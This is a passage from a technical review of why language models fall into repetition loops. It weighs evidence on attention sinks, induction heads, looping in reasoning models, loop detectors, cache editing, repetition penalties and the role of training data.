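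The patch's benefit is less certain than its drawbacks. Yona and colleagues show outputs before and after the patch for two repeated words but give no success rate, and they acknowledge that the patch does not remove the underlying weakness. A causal test would try many repeated words with and without the patch and compare how many copies the model writes before it stops repeating the word.

### A repeated word's probability can fall

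Repetition can also reduce copying in much shorter rows. The fall in copying that Wang reported in *When More Becomes Less* took at most 30 copies and occurred only in a new sentence after the row. Wang tested that position in 13 models, 11 that write text from left to right and two ModernBERT models that fill in a missing word, but tested the position directly after the row in only three.

These are average probabilities for some of them after the opening "The word I keep thinking about is":

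| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 0.668 | 0.372 |

Wang's claim that the fall occurs in all 13 models rests on another measure, the drop from each word's own peak probability to its probability at 30 copies. The peak can itself be at 30 copies, so this drop can be zero but never negative. Its average over many words will therefore almost always be positive, even if most of the words' probabilities never fall. The average curves are more informative, and they don't all fall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell by 30 copies after only one of the five sentence openings. Across all models, openings and words, 55% of the individual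 curves peaked at ten copies or fewer and then lost more than 30% of their height, while 32% roughly levelled off.

Wang also removed the row or replaced it with other words in four models. With no row, 30 random nouns, or 30 copies of "table", the target word had a probability of about 0.001 or less. Thirty words related in meaning raised it to between 0.012 and 0.031, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 for 30 copies of the word itself. These controls show that the exact word has to appear for its probability to rise much. They are weaker evidence about the fall in probability, because no control kept three copies of the word and added 27 other words, which would separate the effect of more copies from that of a longer text.

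A smaller pilot comes closer to that control. Its prompts gave the target word once as an answer, then added either more copies of it or unrelated words. Only the copies made the probability rise and then fall, and the fall was slight. In OLMo-2-7B, the average probability kept rising, from 0.27 with one added copy to 0.62 with 30.

The wording of the new sentence does not seem to be the cause, because the average still fell in all four models that Wang tested with openings that call for the repeated word, such as "That word again:".

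The attention measurements rule out the simple explanation that the models stop attending to the copies. As the row grew from three to 30 copies, total attention to it in the last layer rose from 0.06 to 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.03 to 0.24 in OLMo-2-7B, much as in the smaller Qwen model. In ModernBERT-large it stayed fairly flat, at 0.09 and 0.14. Attention sinks would produce more attention and less copying, but Wang does not claim that they are responsible, and a row of 30 is far shorter than the rows that Yona and colleagues needed. However, the prompts begin with the row, and a short row can be enough at the start of a text. Recording the sink neurons during Wang's test would help to establish whether sinks are responsible.

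### One word and a whole phrase

Natural loops usually repeat more than one token. One example in *Repetition Neurons* is "I'm not sure if it's the right one for me", and Gemma-2B repeated that sentence without diverging from it. GPT-2 Small predicts a repeated passage almost perfectly starting the second time it appears, according to *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023).

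An induction head has many more matches when a single word repeats than when a phrase does. If one word fills 200 tokens, nearly every position follows a copy of the current token, so the head has about 199 matches. A ten-token phrase repeated over the same length gives it about 20, one per copy, and each match follows a token that occurs only once in the phrase, which identifies the place.

The missing predecessor does not explain why a model stops repeating the word. All 199 matches in the row hold the same token, so the head should copy the right word whichever one it attends to. If anything, more matches should make another copy more likely, which fits the overshoot when users request a fixed number of repetitions. But nothing in the row shows how far along it the model is. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, the representations of identical tokens alone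 no longer distinguish one copy from another. A model in that state would have difficulty telling the 100th copy from the 500th.

Overshooting and drifting away may happen at different lengths of repetition. For the first few hundred copies, induction heads and other copying components would make another copy more likely, so the model would run past its target. Much later, the copies would become sinks and the copying would break down. Llama 3 8B, which both groups tested, fits this order. It overshot with targets of up to 512 copies but needed about 4,000 to form sinks.

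The breakdown might occur because a sink passes on little information. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. If the copies' value vectors become equally small, an induction head could still attend to the copies but would add little to the word's logit. In the earlier toy calculation for phrase loops, cutting the head's contribution to a tenth would let the rival token win at any number of copies.

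A repeated phrase should avoid this breakdown because its tokens have different value vectors, so the first-layer average never reduces to just one of them. Kiya and colleagues tested part of this by inserting one different token near the start of a row of 64. In three of their five models, the copies after the inserted token lost their extreme activations. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two, Mistral 7B and Pythia-1B. Yona and colleagues found that some sequences without exact repetition activate the same neurons, so variety is not complete protection.

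The experiments show how sinks form in a row of copies, at least in several models. It is only an inference that sinks weaken induction heads, that overshooting turns into drifting as the row grows, and that phrase loops last because they form no sinks. Mahaut and Franzon compared natural and prompted loops of the same phrases, so their design does not isolate the length of the cycle. A direct test would give one model 4,000 tokens of repetition with cycles of one, two and ten tokens, and record the activity of the sink neurons, the output of the induction heads and the probability of the next token in each. If the explanation is right, the probability should collapse only in the row with the one-token cycle, at the point where the induction heads' output shrinks.

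## Loops in reasoning models and in long outputs

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. A loop in these steps can use up the output limit before the model gives an answer. Models also repeat text for a good reason, when they go back over earlier steps to check them. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of loops in what the models had failed to learn rather than in a particular component.

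### Looping on contest problems

They gave nine open reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. An answer counted as looping if the same 30-token sequence occurred in it at least 20 times.

| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
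| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within the Qwen and OpenThinker families, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 models are distilled students, trained on text written by a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a main cause of looping. But the students are also much smaller than the teacher, so the comparison does not separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

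Most models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more often on easier problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end, so difficulty cannot explain all the loops.

Models looped less at higher temperatures, which is why most developers recommend a fairly high one. But the students' answers were still longer than the teacher's, even at temperatures where the students rarely looped.

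Pipis and colleagues also tested whether the text before a loop forces a model to loop. In one problem, OpenThinker3 1.5B had to pair twelve letters into six words. It kept restating, in slightly different words, that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order, then repeated one sentence until the output ended. The researchers cut the text just before this loop and generated five greedy continuations with each model. The student looped in all five and the teacher in none.

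In another problem, they cut the text after the student had begun repeating the same lines of arithmetic. This time the teacher got stuck in the same loop in all five continuations. The two cases suggest that a stronger model can avoid entering a loop but may not escape one that is already in the text. These are only two examples, though, and the problems differ.

### Two causes in a graph task

Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path through a graph so that they could study the causes of looping under controlled conditions. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths run from the root, each to a different end point. One end point is the goal. The prompt lists all the connections and names the start and the goal. In the training examples, each step moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect model with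 greedy decoding would therefore go straight to the goal.

The difficult step is at the root, where only one of the five connections leads to the goal. A model that cannot tell them apart does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally, which gives each connection 0.14. Returning to the start still has 0.3, so greedy decoding returns to the start, comes back to the root and faces the same choice. In general, if p is the probability of the easy step and n is the number of options that the model confuses, the easy step wins when

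p > (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3, three confusable options are enough. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion because the model takes an easy step when the useful one is hard to learn.

The trained model behaved similarly. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. It did not loop on a graph with shorter paths, where the right connection is easier to learn. The researchers also trained a version on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths. At temperature 1, this version reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect model. A higher temperature reduced the looping but did not correct the probabilities that caused it.

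The second cause does not require a difficult step. In this version, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start only after reaching a wrong end point. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model tended to give the same path a slightly higher probability each time it returned to the start. With greedy decoding, it kept trying that path and reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% with sampling.

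The model's first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, and its second choice was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never outputs the second choice, so copying earlier output could explain why the first choice persisted but not why the second did. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths removed the loops under greedy decoding.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed a padding error that had affected the original graph experiments. It is less certain how well the graph represents real reasoning. The teacher's success with the letter problem is consistent with the first cause, but nobody can list every possible next step in a real chain of reasoning and measure its probability, as can be done in the graph.

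### The possible role of induction heads

Pipis and colleagues never mention induction heads or examine any attention heads. Their first cause would produce loops even in a model whose only input is the current node, because the easy step has the highest probability on the first visit. This explains how a loop can start with no earlier copy to match.

Induction heads could still take part in the graph task. If the prompt lists a connection from node 29 to node 22, a head that finds "29" in the list and copies the next token will follow the path correctly. At the root, it finds five matches, and copying does not determine which one to follow. The loop may therefore begin because of this ambiguity rather than because copying dominates. This is only a possible interpretation, as no one has looked for such heads in these models.

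Copying has a more obvious role in what Pipis and colleagues call a catalyst. In two real traces from OpenThinker3 1.5B, the probability of the most likely token rose toward 1 as the loop continued, as in the self-reinforcement experiments on older models. In the graph model, the probability of returning to the start at first stayed about the same or fell over repeated visits, even as copies of that move accumulated in the text. It rose toward 1 only when one training example in a thousand was an endless loop. Earlier copies in the text are therefore not enough to make a transformer more confident with each round, at least in this task.

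### When meaning repeats before wording

*Circular Reasoning* (January 2026) examines the stage before the exact repetition. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, with 100 each for square roots, long division, Newton's method, the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. They distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. These are some of the rates with moderate sampling for the open models and default settings for the commercial ones:

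| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Numerical loops occurred in all kinds of model, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models and stayed below 3% in base and instruction-tuned models. Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and model size. The total looping rate fell with size in the distilled Qwen models, but in Qwen3 it stayed between 27% and 31% from 8 to 32 billion parameters. The advantage of larger models on AIME may therefore not apply to every model family or task.

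A numerical loop can begin with correct copying. Dividing 1 by 7 gives 0.142857142857…, and an induction head would help the model continue the digits. The model errs when it continues past the requested precision. LoopBench caps that precision at 500 digits so that an endless expansion counts as a loop.

Statement loops develop differently. Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its last-layer activations and grouped the sentences of a chain into 200 clusters. In their example from R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, the text began cycling through the same clusters well before any sentence recurred word for word. The model seemed to repeat the same ideas in new wording first. The clusters are only a rough measure of meaning, because sentences could also be grouped together for having a similar form, such as opening with "Wait". But the letter-pairing example from Pipis and colleagues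 also went from paraphrase to exact repetition.

This order is a problem for the idea that exact-match copying starts these loops. For example, a model might write "Wait, the total may be wrong" and later "But let me check that sum again". The sentences make nearly the same point but share no words, so an induction head that needs an exact match has nothing to copy. Even if both began with "Wait", a long chain would contain many sentences that begin that way and continue differently, so the head's matches would support competing continuations.

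Once a whole sentence recurs, each of its tokens has appeared before with a clear next token, and exact-match copying can keep the loop going. Heads that match by category, like the false induction heads in GPT-J, might contribute before that point, but Duan and colleagues did not test for them.

One proposal is that reaching an impasse triggers statement loops. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal texts, words like "But" and "Wait", where the model is uncertain how to continue, became unusually frequent just before the loops and received an unusually large share of attention. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the attention causes the loop or only accompanies the repeated attempts to solve the problem.

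Duan and colleagues explain the persistence of loops by a V-shaped attention pattern, with much attention on the attention sinks at the start of the text and on the most recent tokens, and little in between. Once the recent text repeats, it receives even more attention, which makes the same tokens more probable. Induction heads could contribute to this pattern, but so could heads that simply prefer nearby text. Duan and colleagues count the last 128 tokens as recent, so if a cycle is shorter than that, an induction head attending one cycle back also adds to the attention on recent tokens. They did not measure prefix-matching scores, and they mention induction heads only as related work.

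### Predicting a loop

If the meaning starts to cycle first, a monitor might detect the loop before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to score each sentence's activations, with a higher score for states that resemble a loop, and added up the scores:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

where x_i is the score of sentence i and r is the typical score in normal text. The sum grows when scores stay above normal and returns to zero when they stay below. An alarm requires S to remain above a threshold for several sentences.

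Across eight models, the method predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal texts, a rate the paper describes as low. The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal texts. If loops were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false. For example, if 5% of 1,000 outputs loop, a method that catches 74% of loops and wrongly flags 24% of normal outputs gives 37 correct alarms and 228 false ones.

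In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) object that Duan and colleagues tuned their threshold to detect loops, not to warn of them. For their own test, De Negri and colleagues used linear classifiers on the activations of three instruction-tuned models, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of normal responses in a validation set raised an alarm. They counted a loop as starting when the repeated passage first appeared, before any of it recurred.

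| Model | Loops flagged before the first copy | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% |

The percentages are shares of the loops that triggered any alarm. Rules based on the text or on the model's confidence did little better than random alarms, because repetition and high confidence appear only after a cycle is complete.

In Apertus and Llama, the activations contain some sign of a coming loop before there is anything to copy. Part of that sign may be response length, since loops in these models usually began at a point where normal responses had already ended. On prompts from new sources, the Llama classifier gave an early warning for only 20% of the loops it flagged.

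### Editing the key-value cache

*LoopGuard* (April 2026) waits until a loop has formed, then removes the repeated text from the key-value cache. It checks for three signs: fewer than 20% of recent tokens are distinct, the recent text compresses to less than 12% of its size, and a run of confident predictions has lasted about six steps. It acts only if at least two of these signs are present and either new tokens have almost stopped appearing or the end of the text is repeating at a short interval. It does nothing in the first 64 tokens or for 32 tokens after an intervention. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text the next time.

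The reason for editing the cache is that a loop keeps recreating the conditions for itself. In the Qwen and Llama models tested, position affects an attention score only through the distance between two tokens. If the text repeats every P tokens, the query q and the keys k are nearly the same as they were P tokens earlier:

q_t ≈ q_{t−P} and k_i ≈ k_{i−P}, so score(t, i) ≈ score(t−P, i−P)

Each head therefore attends to almost the same place in the cycle in each repetition. The argument applies to any attention head, not only induction heads. LoopGuard's success is causal evidence that attention to the repeated text sustains these loops, but it does not show which heads are responsible.

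The researchers compared it with the full cache and with two methods that save memory. StreamingLLM keeps the first tokens and the most recent ones, while H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. They used two sets of loop-inducing prompts, also called LoopBench but unrelated to the 700 problems by Duan and colleagues. In one set, the model had to give names from news transcripts in a fixed format. In the other, it had to interpret a story, correct itself, expand the interpretation and repeat. The last column shows the score out of 100 on questions about long documents.

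| Cache | Names, Qwen3-1.7B | Names, Llama 3.2 1B | Stories, Qwen3-1.7B | Stories, Llama 3.2 1B | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 50.5 |
| StreamingLLM | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 21.1 |
| H2O | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 33.7 |
| LoopGuard | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 53.6 |

H2O did worst on the story prompts, probably because repeated tokens receive so much attention that it keeps them and discards other text.

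LoopGuard solves the problem less well than its impressive figures suggest. The researchers counted an output as a loop only if it had the low variety and high compressibility that LoopGuard detects and ran almost to the length limit. They did not check whether the extracted names were right, so an output that stopped earlier with a wrong or incomplete list counted as a success. The story prompts also call for endless repetition, so ending the answer means disobeying them.

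LoopGuard's effect on ordinary tasks is less certain than the question scores suggest. Answers in that test are usually a few words long, and LoopGuard cannot intervene in the first 64 tokens, so the test may never have triggered the loop detector. In that case, its effect on long, legitimate repetition remains unmeasured. The researchers also acknowledge that the detector may miss text that repeats the same meaning in different words, which is how the statement loops in reasoning models seem to begin.

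### Repetition penalties and n-gram blocking

The LoopGuard experiments did not include the simpler and more common remedies, which change the choice of the next token. A standard repetition penalty, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes each token that has already occurred and, if its logit is positive, divides the logit by a factor such as 1.2. N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text.

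Suppose a program needs the line "for i in range(n):" twice. If each word is one token, blocking repeated four-token sequences forbids "range" after the second "for i in", however high its probability. A repetition penalty can cause the same mistake. If "range" has a logit of 9 and the unused word "reversed" has 7.8, dividing by 1.2 lowers "range" to 7.5, and greedy decoding writes "reversed". LoopGuard would not intervene here, because one repeated line does not produce several persistent signs of a loop. It could still intervene on a long table with nearly identical rows.

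The penalty also becomes less useful in a long output, because after thousands of tokens the alternative word has probably occurred too. If the penalty applies to both words above, their logits become 7.5 and 6.5, and their order does not change. With positive logits, penalising every candidate by the same factor is equivalent to raising the temperature, which does not affect greedy decoding. N-gram blocking ends exact loops, but the model can still repeat the same failed attempt in other words.

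DRY, a newer penalty, targets repeated sequences instead of single tokens. It searches for an earlier occurrence of the text's current ending and lowers the logit of the token that followed it, more strongly for longer matches. This is almost the opposite of what an induction head does. DRY restarts the match at certain tokens, called sequence breakers, to protect formatting. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) cites a large evaluation in which DRY roughly halved the rate of loops, and removing the breakers damaged formatting but reduced loops only slightly further. The breakers also limit how large the penalty can grow, so some loops can persist.

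The same paper describes a side effect of nucleus sampling and similar methods. If the looping token has a probability of 0.96 and the threshold is 0.95, the method excludes every other token, so sampling can no longer end the loop by chance.

Software can also ignore a penalty without warning. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports that, in the program where Llama 3.1 8B looped in 13% of episodes, frequency penalties affected sampling but not greedy decoding.

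Another option is to stop the output. *EMO* (2026) ends a Llama response longer than 4,000 tokens when new tokens have become rare in three successive windows. On a calibration set, this caught 97% of looping responses and no normal ones. Stopping responses this way had almost no effect on accuracy, because looping responses were nearly always wrong. It saves computation but does not recover the answer.

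### How common loops are now

No developer seems to have published a loop rate for its current models in 2026. Independent measurements mostly cover smaller or older models, and the rates depend heavily on how a loop is defined. When Pipis and colleagues lowered their criterion to a 10-token sequence occurring ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They inspected the additional cases from their models and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a formula the model used repeatedly.

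Other studies count repeated attempts as well as repeated text. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined only failed AIME answers and counted those that kept resuming from a step the model had already rejected. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) classed an answer as looping if it met any of four criteria, including more than 20 self-correction phrases. 56.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers looped, but these were correct more often than the others (25.9% against 16.1%), so the criteria must also capture much useful checking. Rewarding individual steps in training, instead of whole answers, lowered the looping rate from 48.1% to 26.5%.

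AI agents, which act by calling external tools, can loop by repeating an action rather than a sentence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that, in 12.4% of samples, one model made the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row.

| Study | Models and text | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Negri and colleagues | Three 7–8B instruction-tuned models, mixed prompts, sampling | Repeats until the length limit | About 3% to 9% |
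| Pipis and colleagues | Nine reasoning models, AIME, greedy | 30 tokens, 20 times | 4% to 76% |
| *When Does In-Context Search Help?* | Two distilled Qwen models, failed AIME answers | Resumes from a rejected step | 52% and 83% greedy, 38% and 48% nucleus |
| *Circular Reasoning* | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, AIME 2025 | Numerical or statement loop | 0% |
| *Circular Reasoning* | The same two models, LoopBench | Numerical or statement loop | About 5% to 7% |

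The first row is the closest to ordinary use, but its rate still depends on the prompts. Apertus looped in only 24 of about 12,000 responses to prompts from two other sources. The zero for the commercial models is weak evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and a true rate of several per cent could easily produce no loops. Both models also date from 2025, so their rates may not apply to the models that have replaced them.

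## Training data, copying circuits and loops

Pipis and colleagues traced loops to steps that a model had failed to learn. In an older account, models loop because they learn to repeat from the repetition in human writing. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) tested this account by varying how much repetition a model could learn from.

### Training on sorted text

They measured repetition with a score called rep-2:

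rep-2 = 1 − (distinct pairs of adjacent words) / (all pairs of adjacent words)

A text in which no pair recurs scores 0. A 128-token output that repeats one ten-token phrase throughout has 10 distinct pairs among its 127, so it scores 0.92. Harmless repeats of common pairs such as "of the" also raise the score, so it measures all repetition, not only loops.

Li and colleagues took five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions and two sets of scientific papers. They sorted each collection by rep-2, cut it into six parts with the same number of words, and trained a separate 12-layer GPT-2 model on each part. Every model then continued texts from the collection's full test set with greedy decoding. In all five collections, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text.

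This is a correlation, and sorting texts by repetition probably also sorts them by subject and style. Models trained on equally repetitive text from different collections produced different amounts of repetition, so repetition in the training text is not the only influence.

The models' output was also more than ten times as repetitive as their training text. Imitating human writers would not alone produce this increase, so something in the network or the decoding rule must add to it. Self-reinforcement under greedy decoding is an obvious candidate.

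The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 7B, whose outputs had a rep-2 score of 47.8%. Fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a score of 5.5%, lowered its score to 15.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, which scored 10.3%, raised its score to 54.1%. But the two datasets differ in more than repetition, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one using the sorted parts.

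### Hiding repeated words during training

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the whole training text but changed what the model could attend to. Whenever a pair of words occurred more than once in a passage, they hid all its occurrences from attention with a probability of 0.6. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but often without access to the earlier copy. They made a new random choice for each layer and hid nothing after training. In a control, they hid the same number of random tokens.

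The table shows the rep-2 scores of the outputs.

| Training text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated pairs hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.05% | 38.33% | 9.78% | 3.56% |
| Court opinions | 51.74% | 38.82% | 10.15% | 2.77% |
| Web pages | 73.96% | 63.43% | 25.24% | 4.53% |

Hiding repeated pairs reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens did. It also worked when fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, giving a repetition score of 11.36%, compared with 54.26% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, prediction got worse, with perplexity rising from 21.98 to 28.26 on Wikipedia and from 80.37 to 107.02 on web pages.

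This is good causal evidence, but it supports the induction account as much as the training-data account. The training text stayed the same, and only the chance to learn from earlier copies changed. An induction circuit needs access to the earlier copy at two steps, first in the previous-token head and then in the induction head, and hiding the pair blocks both. Because the choice to hide it was independent for each layer, a circuit spanning two particular layers would have had both steps open at most 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Li and colleagues did not examine attention heads, so it is unknown whether their models formed fewer induction heads.

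Another of their tests suggests why ordinary training rewards copying. They sorted 300 repeated pairs from Wikipedia by purpose. About half were grammatical, a quarter were set phrases such as "pair of", and a quarter concerned the article's subject, such as the name of a species. When they hid the earlier occurrence of a pair from an ordinary model, the probability of the later one fell noticeably only for pairs about the subject. An induction head should be most useful for these pairs, which may also explain part of the increase in perplexity.

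Li and colleagues go further and argue that several other remedies work because they penalise repetition, but their evidence for this is weaker. ScaleGrad, an existing method that penalises words that have already appeared in the text, reduced rep-2 on Wikipedia from 47.05% to 12.49%. When the penalty was restricted to repeated words, which made up 19% of the total, rep-2 was 17.53%. Penalising the same number of random earlier words gave 22.97%, so most of the benefit did not depend on choosing the repeated ones. DITTO had halved repeated four-token sequences in Xu and colleagues' tests, but reduced them only from 32.6% to 28.3% in Li and colleagues' tests.

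### Duplicate documents damage induction heads

A phrase can repeat within one passage of training data, or a whole document can repeat across the training set. Li and colleagues studied the first kind of repetition. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues studied the second in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) and found that it weakens induction heads.

"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" describes models trained on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest many repeats of a small sample. Performance suffered most at intermediate numbers of repeats. When 10% of the training tokens came from repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did much less harm.

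Their proposed explanation is that memorising the repeated sample uses up capacity. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half its size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly but predicts everything else like the smaller one, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising even though the model gets worse on new text. A large number of different documents is hard to memorise, and memorising very few takes little capacity, which would explain why the damage peaks at numbers in between.

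Repeated training data harmed copying more than general prediction. The researchers tested copying on the first paragraph of Harry Potter, copied 11 times. When 3% of training tokens were repeated at the most harmful rate, some models copied only as well as ordinary models a third of their size, though in general performance they matched models at most 1.15 times smaller. Prefix-matching scores fell, on average, to those of models 1.47 times smaller, although one passage of the paper gives a factor of 2.

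Ordinary models predict a repeated paragraph better with each extra copy, which is the self-reinforcement effect. In a two-layer model trained with 50% repeated data, at the most harmful rate of repetition, the loss did not fall as copies were added. Such a model should be less likely to get stuck through self-reinforcement, but Hernandez and colleagues measured its predictions and not its generated text.

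A later scaling study, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), found that the increase in overall prediction loss from repeating training data grows faster than the number of repeats and is steeper for larger models. For copying specifically, the 2022 results imply that removing duplicate documents could leave a model with stronger induction heads.

### Which repeated pairs produce induction heads

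Language models form induction heads because passages in their training text contain repetition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition a model needs to form them. They separated two properties of the training text, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that could trigger induction, such as a second "Mrs" after "Mrs Dursley". Reliability is how often "Dursley" then follows.

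They trained 60 small two-layer models, each on artificial text with a different combination of the two. The text followed the word-pair statistics of ordinary web pages, apart from the repeats the researchers controlled. They then fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each model. The curve reaches a score of 0.5 where

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The required reliability falls from about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01 to 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.9.

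Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency in the fitted model. Training on text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but training on text with the values reversed produced none, even though both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. In the second text, a copying rule would be wrong nine times out of ten, so learning it would not help.

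The researchers also varied how many passages of natural text contained any repeated pair. More such passages led to higher prefix-matching scores, and at 30% the heads did not form. The models in these experiments were small, but the finding about when the heads form extends to Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. With batches of B passages of C tokens, they form after about

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

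whatever the size of the model. For Pythia's settings of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly 400 training steps. It offers a way to date the natural loops that Mahaut and Franzon saw early in training. If Pythia already loops before that point, induction heads cannot be the original cause.

These experiments do not support a simple account in which more repetition in the training text strengthens induction heads and stronger heads cause more loops. Duplicate documents can weaken the heads, and unreliable repeats fail to produce them. The experiments also did not test whether stronger heads cause more loops. Aoyama and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues measured heads without counting loops, while Li and colleagues measured repetitive output without examining heads. A proper test would vary reliable repetition in the training text and record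 prefix-matching scores and loop rates in the same models.

### Training without credit for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the EMNLP 2026 conference, came close to such a test. Its method, HAPAX, trains a model on ordinary text but ignores how well the model predicts any token that completes a pair already present in the passage. At the second "Mrs Dursley", for instance, the model's prediction of "Dursley" doesn't count. An earlier version of the paper was titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*.

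HAPAX is a training method that leaves out of the loss any token an induction head could correctly predict by copying from earlier in the context. In models with one billion parameters trained on the Pile, it left out 31.7% of the tokens. A stricter variant also treated similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and left out 52.5%. When the models had to continue a repeated string of 25 random tokens, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than with ordinary training, and 89% lower with the stricter variant.

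Having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain the drop. In a control that left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens, accuracy after 5,000 steps was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for HAPAX. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, but only one head in the HAPAX model did. Of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

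HAPAX probably penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. If "Mrs Dursley" appears first and "Mrs Potter" later, "Potter" forms a new pair and still counts toward the training loss. The model is therefore graded where copying the earlier pair would be wrong but not where it would be right. That could explain why so many of the remaining heads suppress copying.

The effect on in-context learning depended on whether the answer was in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent with five examples.

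| Test | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 | 30.7 |
| Find the person named in a text | 72.0 | 19.9 | 25.8 |
| 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| The same 34 tasks, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| Sentiment, right label absent from the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 | 0.0 |

HAPAX made models much worse at tasks that require picking an answer out of the prompt. On tasks such as naming a country's capital, it did about as well as ordinary training on average, and better when no example shared the right answer. The stricter variant did worse than ordinary training on both averages, perhaps because it also removed much that was useful to learn.

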